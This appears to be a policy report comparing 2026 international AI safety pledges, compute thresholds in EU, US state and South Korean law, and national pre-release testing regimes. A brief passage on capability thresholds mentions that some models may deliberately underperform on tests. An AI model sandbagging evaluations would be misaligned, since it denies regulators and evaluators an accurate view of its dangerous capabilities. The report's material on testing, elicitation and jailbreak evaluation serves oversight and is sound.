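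Companies promise more than governments do. They commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment covers dangers that can arise before release, which a duty to test before release might miss, but it does not cover copies of a model that other people have already downloaded. The signatories acknowledge that users can also strip the safeguards from downloadable models, but companies promise nothing specific about this either.

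The language on outside testing is much weaker than in September. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistently with existing practices and arrangements. A company that thinks outside testing is inappropriate for a particular model could refuse it without breaking its promise. The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts. Within seven weeks, they asked companies for mandatory testing and then accepted a promise with these exceptions. They may have softened the wording to get the companies to sign.

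The signatories are even more cautious about incidents. They commit in general terms to share information and build early warning systems, but they only recognise "the value of" strengthening existing arrangements so that everyone classifies incidents in the same way, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Until they agree on a classification, a country that reports ten incidents may have had fewer than a country that reports two.

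### Who signed, and when

Both 2026 texts were open to new signatures, and official pages differ on who had signed. The Finnish list of 21 September has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed 21 countries and the Commission.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations on 9 November. The next day, Government.nl listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

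The wording also differs between versions. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version leaves it out. Canada may have posted an earlier draft, but verification is one of the hardest subjects in AI diplomacy, so the difference could matter if governments later argue about what they agreed to.

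| Text | Signatories, with the date of the count | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU, 21 May 2024 | Signed | Absent |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU, 22 May 2024 | Signed | Absent |
| Paris summit statement | About 60 countries, February 2025 | Absent | Signed |
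| New Delhi Declaration | 88 countries and international organisations, 21 February 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| September call | 20 countries and the European Commission, 21 September 2026; 21 countries and the Commission, 22 September | Absent | Absent |
| Paris Call | 6 governments, 9 November 2026; 9 governments, 10 November | Absent | Absent |

The United States and China have signed only the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, which commit signatories to little. Neither has signed the two texts that call for the most specific action, although their companies build nearly all frontier models. If keeping dangerous models out of circulation is a weakest-link problem, new signatures from states without frontier developers do little to solve it.

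Other important states sign some calls and not others. Stanciuc noted that the UK, France, Japan and India had also not signed the September call, and France's absence was the headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France, Japan and the UK then joined the Paris Call, but 15 of the 20 countries on the Finnish list, including Germany, Singapore, Australia and Spain, had not done so by 10 November.

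The companies partly make up for the missing governments. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks but the United States did not sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta and Chinese developers did not.

### The promises side by side

The table gives the main promises in each text. For the September call, the actors are those whom the leaders asked to act.

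| Text | Who acts | Verb | Promise or request | Unit, baseline or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Governments | Resolve | Support a network of safety research | None |
| Bletchley Declaration | Companies | Encouraged to | Be open about plans to reduce harmful capabilities | None |
| Seoul Declaration | Governments | Support | Create or expand safety institutes | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Governments | Plan | Propose thresholds for severe risk | Before the February 2025 summit |
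| Paris summit statement | Governments | Will continue | Address risks to the integrity of information | None |
| New Delhi Declaration | Governments | Take note of | A shared collection of safety tools | None |
| September call | Companies | Called on to | Accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation | None |
| September call | Governments and regional organisations | Called on to | Coordinate standards and share incident reports | None |
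| September call | UN member states | Called on to explore | Create an institution that can convene states | Capability thresholds, undefined |
| Paris Call | All signatories | Commit | Establish a common framework for evaluation | None |
| Paris Call | All signatories | Agree | Publish non-sensitive findings | A standardised format, undefined |
| Paris Call | All signatories | Recognise the value of | Classify incidents in the same way | None |
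| Paris Call | Governments | Commit | Offer channels for whistleblowers | None |
| Paris Call | Governments | Recognise the need to | Clarify legal responsibility | None |
| Paris Call | Companies | Commit | Build shutdown mechanisms | None |
| Paris Call | Companies | Commit | Support outside evaluation where appropriate | None |

A reviewer can rank some of these promises. "Commit" is a stronger verb than "recognise", and a request for mandatory testing is stricter than a promise of testing where appropriate. The verbs also became firmer in November 2026, though more for companies than for governments.

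But the reviewer could not add up the promises, because the number of whistleblower channels does not measure how much danger they remove. The reviewer also could not judge whether the promises are enough, even against the September signatories' clear aim of keeping humans in control of AI.

Other international documents on AI seem to have similar weaknesses. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) analysed 13 documents that the EU, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe issued between 2018 and 2025. A computer program grouped the sentences of all 13 by topic, and a legal researcher marked the concepts in six of them. The researcher found 75 concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six documents.

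International bodies share much of their vocabulary, but Golpayegani and colleagues warn that the bodies use words such as "trustworthy" to express different values. They also found a gap between high-level values and the means of putting them into practice. They recommend technical standards, benchmarks and better measurement methods to close this gap.

This only partly supports the pattern in the summit texts. Golpayegani and colleagues recorded which concepts each document mentions but did not check whether its promises have units, baselines or dates. Eight of the 13 documents come from the EU, and none is a summit declaration.

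The most useful finding here may be that earlier EU documents concentrated on ethical principles, while later ones dealt more with enforcement, classes of risk and technical compliance. This shift was clearest in the EU's AI Act and its guidelines. The Act is the only regulation in the sample, which suggests that governments become more precise when they write laws that someone has to enforce.

### Whether to start loosely

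The Paris Call suggests an argument for vague first promises. Its signatories say they aim to lay the foundations for safe adoption, and they want evaluation methods that keep pace with what models can do. A limit agreed in 2026 might soon be out of date, and a badly chosen one could be hard to remove. It may therefore make sense to agree first on how to test models and publish the results, and to set limits once governments can compare the results. Macron also emphasised that every participant had made commitments, and some of the companies would probably not have signed a text with fixed limits.

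The French group CeSIA (Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA) complains that the Paris Call lacks a means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc, who also points out that the text sets no shared risk limits. In *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"), CeSIA predicts that governments and companies will abandon, bypass or ignore voluntary principles. It wants common red lines, which are things that no AI system may do or that no one may do with AI. An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check compliance. In September 2025, CeSIA supported a global appeal that asked governments to agree on such lines by the end of 2026.

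The record so far supports CeSIA on one point. Governments have had three years to tighten the promises they made at Bletchley Park, and they let their one real deadline pass. Vague wording did not get everyone to join either, since the United States and China stayed out of the Paris Call. But a stricter text might have had even fewer signatories, and governments have had only a few weeks to carry out the Paris Call. Its promise of comparable test results would be a good basis for later limits if governments keep it. However, the promise has no deadline, so it will be hard to say when they have failed.

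CeSIA's alternative would still leave the measurement problem. CeSIA accepts that data centres differ from nuclear sites but thinks some inspection methods would carry over. IAEA inspectors can weigh nuclear material, and they treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount at which a bomb becomes possible, but AI inspectors have no equivalent quantity to measure. A red line has the advantage that nobody needs to add anything up, because each state either keeps to it or does not. But if states agreed to ban models that give novices effective help with biological weapons, they would still need a test for effective help that both Washington and Beijing accepted.

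## Compute thresholds

Training compute is the closest thing AI policy has to a tonne of carbon dioxide. It is a single number that a government can apply to every developer, whatever the developer sells. Developers also must plan their compute use before training, so a government can learn roughly how large a model will be well before its release.

Several governments have written compute thresholds into law. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold has extra duties, such as testing the model or publishing a safety plan. The thresholds measure how much calculation went into a model, although governments are worried about what the model can do. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is exactly ten times as high as one of 10²⁵, but that ratio doesn't measure the difference in what the models can do.

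### Estimating training compute

A language model contains parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model has N parameters and learns from D tokens, its training compute C is roughly:

C ≈ 6ND

For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore needs:

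6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters per token, N should include only that fraction.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also allow developers to estimate training compute from their hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they actually achieve. For example, 16,000 chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would take about 66 days to train the model above. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommends that the EU require both estimates so that officials can investigate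 when the two differ.

The European Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵.

### The thresholds in law

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Threshold (FLOP) | What counts | Other conditions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ | All compute that adds to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning and private synthetic data | None, but the Commission can add or exempt models | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, protect against cyberattack |
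| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training compute, without detailed rules | None | Report to the federal government |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ | The original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Publish a report on each model and report incidents; large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework |
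| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ | As in California | A link to New York; revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Similar to California's |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | In force | 10²⁶ | Cumulative training compute | Further criteria on how advanced and risky the system is | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report the results to the ministry |

The EU amended its AI Act in 2026 but kept the threshold at 10²⁵ (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). A model above the threshold is presumed to be among the most capable, but its developer can try to prove otherwise. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this category. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market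 access*).

In the United States, only individual states have such thresholds in law. California's law applies to every frontier developer but reserves the heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Smaller frontier developers must still publish a report on their models and report incidents, although CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* mistakenly treats the revenue test as a condition for the whole law.

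*New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that New York first defined large developers by compute, then switched to California's revenue test in 2026. The act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, according to the risk-management publisher IRMI.

South Korea's act has been in force since 22 January 2026. It leaves the compute threshold to a government decree, which set it at 10²⁶ floating-point operations. The safety duties apply only to systems that exceed this threshold and meet the ministry's other criteria.

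### When the same number means different things

California and South Korea both set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, but a model just above that number would be covered automatically in California and might not be in South Korea, where the law has additional criteria. Even without such criteria, two laws with the same threshold could treat the same model differently if their rules for counting compute differed.

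Developers often train a model on synthetic data, which is text generated by another AI model. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate this data if the data is not publicly accessible, even for samples the developer throws away. California's law does not mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the original run, 1.5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and 1 × 10²⁵ to generate private training data. Under the EU's counting rules, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Without the synthetic data it is 9.5 × 10²⁵, just under a threshold of 10²⁶. California's list of what counts may not be exhaustive, though, and a court could decide to include synthetic data.

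The rules also differ when one company modifies another's model. In the EU, the second company takes on a provider's duties if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to change a model that took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take on these duties. California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The same company seems to fall short of this, but the law also counts the original training run towards a modified model's total, so a regulator might argue that the company qualifies.

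These differences resemble those between climate pledges with different base years. Governments could remove most of them by agreeing on what to count, as they did for greenhouse gases. But the Commission's guidelines are non-binding, and it expects its list of exclusions to change as technology does. Erben and colleagues also warn that every definition gives developers a reason to design training methods that fall just outside it.

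### Triggers and caps

All five thresholds in the table are triggers, meaning a developer may exceed them but then has extra duties. A cap is a limit that a developer may not exceed. People can easily confuse the two because both use the same unit.

Most treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would set lower thresholds than those in law, and some would include caps. Under Tolga Bilge's proposed treaty, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could develop one above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The 400-billion-parameter model would be illegal under this treaty. In the EU, its developer could release it after doing the required safety work, and in California the developer would have no duties under SB 53.

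A lower cap is stricter than a higher one if both use the same counting rules, but a lower trigger only covers more models. For example, the EU's AI Act also has a trigger of about 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models, above which developers must document their models and have a copyright policy. A government that required outside experts to test every model above 10²⁶ FLOP would cover far fewer models but ask much more of their developers. A reviewer would need to know both the threshold and the duties attached to it to decide which had promised more.

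A law's compute threshold determines how many models it covers. In May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ FLOP and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ therefore covered about six times as many of the listed models as California's threshold of 10²⁶. Both counts are probably too low, since developers rarely publish the training compute of their newest models.

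Reviewers also cannot add thresholds together. They could add up compute if, for instance, every country promised to stay within a national total, but the sum would be a poor measure of danger. Training a hundred models at 10²⁴ FLOP each takes as much compute as training one at 10²⁶ FLOP, but the single large model is probably much more capable. Reviewers could still check whether every country with frontier developers has a threshold at or below an agreed level.

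### Why compute does not measure danger

Training compute is a less stable unit than the tonne, because the same amount produces a more capable model each year as developers improve their training methods, data and model designs.

Compute is also a better guide to some abilities than others. Erben and colleagues discuss an Epoch AI analysis of 231 language models, in which models with more compute were clearly better at predicting the next token. The link is weaker for average scores across many tasks, and compute does not reliably predict performance on any single task. This is a serious weakness for safety policy because governments worry most about a few specific tasks, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

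Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", weakens the link further. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model above generates a trillion tokens of private data, and a student with 20 billion parameters trains on these and nine trillion others. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and generating the data takes about 8 × 10²³. The Commission would count both but not the compute used to train the teacher. The total is 2 × 10²⁴, a fifth of the EU threshold, although the student may have learned much of what the teacher can do.

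According to CSIS, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models if they had cost at least $5 million in compute. The final law has no such rule. CSIS points out that a rule about distillation would miss small, powerful models that developers made in other ways.

Models can also become more capable after training. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, work through a problem at length before answering, and they tend to do better when given more compute to do so. A user who gives a model ten times as long to look for software vulnerabilities may find more of them, but the model's training compute stays the same.

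Compute thresholds can also miss dangerous specialised models. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the ones it covered, or more so. The 2023 US order partly addressed this with a threshold of 10²³ for biological models, a thousand times lower than its general one. None of the current laws in the table has a separate threshold for specialised models. The EU's power to designate models below its threshold might help, but it applies only to general-purpose models, so a model that can only design proteins could fall outside it.

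### A fixed threshold after three years

How quickly a threshold goes out of date depends partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). It used models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well they predicted text, so the estimate may miss recent gains from reasoning training. Some later estimates of the halving time are shorter, but they vary widely.

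If the compute needed for a given level of performance still halves every eight months, it will fall about 23-fold in three years. Training at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would then achieve the performance that takes about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. Developers could therefore match a model that is now well above every threshold in the table while staying just below the lowest one. Given the confidence interval, the reduction could be anywhere from about 6-fold to 150-fold.

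Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the cost of a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That cost is what people pay to run a model on a set of questions. It also depends on the price of chips and on competition between companies, so it is not a measure of training efficiency. Anyone who used it as one would expect a 2,200-fold improvement in three years instead of 23-fold.

The training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. At that rate, the largest models in three years will use 64 to 125 times as much compute as today's, and many more models will pass a fixed threshold.

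A government updating its threshold therefore has to decide what the threshold is for. It would have to lower the threshold to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in three years to keep catching models with the abilities that take 10²⁵ FLOP today. Keeping the threshold at the same distance from the largest models would instead mean raising it to between 6 × 10²⁶ and 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, at least 1,400 times the lowered figure. Two governments with the same threshold today could each update it sensibly and end up with very different laws.

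Erben and colleagues prefer a threshold that rises with the largest models. They recommend that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶, review it twice a year and use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because regulators can examine only a limited number. They also suggest tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. Governments could all adopt such a formula, but they would have to agree on the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret. The drawback is that an older model could remain dangerous after it was no longer among the most advanced.

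Current laws allow thresholds to change but do not settle this question. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, so that the law keeps applying to frontier models.

### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept these problems. The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy but considers it the most suitable measure at present. Erben and colleagues argue that it predicts capability better than other measures available before release, and that outsiders can check it without seeing a company's secrets. Large training runs are also expensive, so the duties mostly fall on companies that can afford to comply.

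Early warning may be the strongest of these arguments. A developer can report its planned compute before there is a model for a regulator to test. The Commission asks developers to estimate compute before the main training run starts and to notify it within two weeks if they expect to pass the threshold. Erben and colleagues think developers usually have this information one to three weeks before that run begins.

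As a first filter, the threshold only has to identify models for regulators to examine closely. It can include some harmless models, because regulators will clear them on examination. Missing a dangerous model is worse, since nobody may ever examine it. The EU can reduce this risk by designating models below the threshold, but only if officials learn about them some other way.

CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that the EU's thresholds depart from technological neutrality, the principle that laws should treat products alike whatever technology is behind them. Two equally capable models could face different rules because one developer trained more efficiently. This criticism is fair where compute alone decides what a developer must do, but it is weaker in the EU, where compute serves as a filter that developers can challenge.

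Compute use is also hard to verify in practice. Regulators could ask cloud companies how much compute a customer used, or investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, but Erben and colleagues doubt that thorough checks are feasible without new laws or international agreements. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that three civil society organisations urged EU leaders in November 2026 to build the capacity to verify compute use and test results, because the most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations.

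### Capability thresholds

Governments could instead use capability thresholds, which the September call mentions but does not define. These are usually if-then commitments, meaning that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, its developer or government must take a certain step. For example, a government might promise that if a model can give a novice effective help with a biological weapon, no company may release it until its safeguards have withstood expert attack.

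Such commitments would cover both small, efficient models and enormous ones, and they would not go out of date as training improved. They might also be easier to agree on. A government that thinks dangerous models are decades away can accept a strict rule because it does not expect to be constrained for a long time.

Current laws use capability thresholds in ways that would be hard to compare. California requires large developers to explain how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but each developer chooses its own thresholds. The EU's threshold is capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission does not treat this as a fixed level, so a model could fall below it when competitors improve, even if the model is as dangerous as before.

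Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose a more precise method. The EU would combine scores from several benchmarks, weighted by a statistical technique, and compare the result with a reference model's. The regulator would choose the reference model, experts would oversee the choice of benchmarks, and the method would change every six months. Another government could copy the method exactly, but if it chose different benchmarks or a different reference model, its threshold would no longer match the EU's.

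Even with the same benchmark, two governments could reach opposite conclusions about a model. Suppose both define a dangerous model as one that completes a certain cyberattack at least half the time. One government allows one attempt per test and finds that the model succeeds 20% of the time. The other allows ten attempts and counts any success, which raises the rate to 89% if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Only the second government would call the model dangerous. Testers can also change the result by giving the model better tools or more time. Some models may deliberately underperform, and Hobbhahn and colleagues' method includes measures to prevent this.

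Governments may also disagree about what to do when a test is inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Luca Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model is dangerous, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to prove that it is safe. If two countries set the same threshold, a model with unclear results could go on sale in one that followed Righetti's assumption but not in one that followed Miotti and Wasil's approach.

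Official standards could narrow these differences, but the EU, whose law is the most detailed, has none yet for general-purpose models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked the European standards bodies to write any, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing.

Governments that wanted comparable capability pledges would have to agree on the capability to test, the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and the pass mark. They would also have to decide how much of the test to publish. Other governments could check a public test, but developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. A secret test is harder to manipulate, but other governments would have to trust whoever ran it.

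## Mandatory testing before release

A government can promise to test models without deciding which capabilities would be too dangerous. The usual promise is "we will require frontier models to be tested before deployment". A developer could meet that requirement by asking its own model a few hundred questions, or by giving a government laboratory months of access to the model. A reviewer would need answers to eight questions before comparing two such promises.

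| Question | Light answer | Demanding answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | The few largest that the public can use | Every model above a lower threshold, including those used only inside the company |
| Which risks? | Offensive language | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Who tests? | The developer | A body that the developer cannot choose or dismiss |
| With what access? | The interface that customers use | A version without safeguards, and the model's weights |
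| For how long? | A day | Several months |
| With how much effort? | One attempt at each task | Many attempts, with tools, expert help and further training |
| What result blocks release? | None | A score fixed in advance |
| What do testers publish? | A statement that they tested the model | Methods, scores and doubts about the results |

### Access, effort and pass marks

Testers who use the ordinary interface measure the model and its safeguards together. If the model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, they cannot tell whether it is able to. Testing a version without safeguards would show this. Testers who have the weights, the parameters set in training, can also train the model further on a dangerous task and see whether its score rises sharply. Two institutes could therefore reach opposite findings about the same model if only one of them tested it with its safeguards in place.

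Effort matters most when a model fails, because testers then have to decide whether it lacks the ability or they did not try hard enough. Evaluators call the work of drawing out an ability elicitation. Suppose a model fails a task on all n attempts, and the attempts are independent. Testers can then be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If every independent attempt to elicit a dangerous capability fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 26% after 10 attempts, 3% after 100, and 1% after 300. A government that reports "no dangerous capability found" after 10 attempts has therefore ruled out much less than one that reports the same after 300. Even the result after 300 attempts covers only the prompts and tools the testers used.

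Developers have written their own rules about which test results should stop a release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compared the policies of 12 companies. Nine set capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and seven addressed eliciting models' full capabilities during testing.

The thresholds differ even for the same danger. For biological weapons, OpenAI asked whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic asked whether a model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Google DeepMind asked how much expected harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. A government that required each company to follow its own policy would enforce three different limits.

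### National arrangements in late 2026

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. The Code names four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers run the tests, usually alongside independent outside evaluators. The Code treats 20 working days as enough time for most evaluations. Each developer also defines its own levels of risk. The Code, as quoted by METR, requires these levels to be measurable and to include at least one that the model has not reached.

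The UK's AI Security Institute has tested many models before release, but it relies on developers' goodwill because it has no legal right to access a model and no power to block its release.

The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 that allow CAISI to test models before release. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, and evaluators from other agencies can take part, including in classified settings.

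President Trump added a second American arrangement on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* orders agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some in industry wanted 14. All three figures are maximums, so one day of access would fall within any of them.

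Outsiders cannot answer most of the other questions. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework in August but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that developers have little room to challenge a designation based on classified evidence and an undefined standard.

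China requires providers of generative AI services that are open to the public and could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration. Providers can do the assessment themselves or hire another company, and the Administration can try the service before accepting the filing. Under a 2024 technical document, since replaced by a national standard, providers had to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The service also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse. The questions mostly concern political content, discrimination, commercial violations and people's rights, so a model could pass all of them and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

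| Question | EU Code | UK institute | CAISI agreements | US order of June 2026 | China's filing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | Evaluation is; signing the Code is not | No | No | No, on paper | Yes |
| Models | Those presumed or designated to carry systemic risk | Those that developers offer | Those that developers offer | Closed models above a secret threshold | Public services of any size that can influence opinion |
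| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Mainly weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | National security | Cyberattacks | Mainly forbidden or harmful content |
| Tester | Developer, usually with outsiders | Institute | CAISI and other agencies | Federal agencies | Provider or a company it hires, with checks by the regulator |
| Access | Enough for the test, including versions with few safeguards | Negotiated | Often with safeguards reduced or removed | Negotiated | The service itself |
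| Time | Usually at least 20 working days | Negotiated | No announced minimum | Up to 30 days | No fixed period |
| Effort | Enough to match realistic misuse | The institute's choice | No announced minimum | Secret | At least 1,000 sampled questions in the 2024 document |
| Result that blocks release | Risk above the developer's own limit | None | None | None, on paper | A failed assessment or refused filing |
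| Publication | Summaries where needed | Selected findings | Selected findings | None so far | A list of approved services |

China's arrangement is the only one in the table with a published numerical pass mark. This makes it the easiest to compare with another test of the same kind, but it largely omits the danger that most worries the other governments.

The first row is also a poor guide to how strict an arrangement is. The June order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Yet *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 "customer by customer". According to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (AsiaOne, 2026), hours after OpenAI confirmed the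 restriction, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model.

The Chinese business outlet Yicai covered the same events in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). It reported that the Commerce Department had used an export-control order to make Anthropic take two models offline earlier that month. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the outlet that companies could not really refuse once the White House considered a model a security risk. 高 also reported that the voluntary tests would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. This exemption is surprising because a developer cannot recall a downloaded model if someone later finds a danger.

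### Auditors and American bills

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a further accord, which Duball identifies in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). They later agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

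Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, which may or may not involve testing a model. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its testing procedure every time, even if the procedure was too weak to find anything. A reviewer should therefore list audits separately from tests.

Congress has several stricter proposals before it. In September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A month later, Sen. Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework that would give the federal government a role in testing, Roll Call reported in *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

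*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more detailed texts from late 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards before internal or external deployment |
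| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

A reviewer can rank SAFE above FRONTIER with reasonable confidence. SAFE and MONITOR are harder to rank because SAFE covers more uses and puts officials in charge of the tests, while MONITOR requires approval before every release. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, but note that most of its measures would begin only after 18 months. Either of the others might therefore do more on its first day in force.

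### When several institutes test one model

The safety institutes have tried to find out how much their results depend on method. Their international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has run three joint testing exercises.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test, a pilot, in November 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on whether it invented facts when answering from a given text, and on its abilities in several languages. They found that small differences in method could affect the results, and so could the techniques companies use to run a large model more cheaply. Two institutes can therefore get different scores for a model with the same name and weights if they run it on different services.

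For the second exercise, in February 2025, Singapore led participants from nine jurisdictions in tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The participants used ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

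The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm. Human reviewers and an AI judge did not always agree when marking the answers. The participants concluded that they needed clearer instructions for human reviewers and translations suited to each culture. For example, a literal translation of an English prompt about fraud may describe a scam that nobody in Kenya would attempt.

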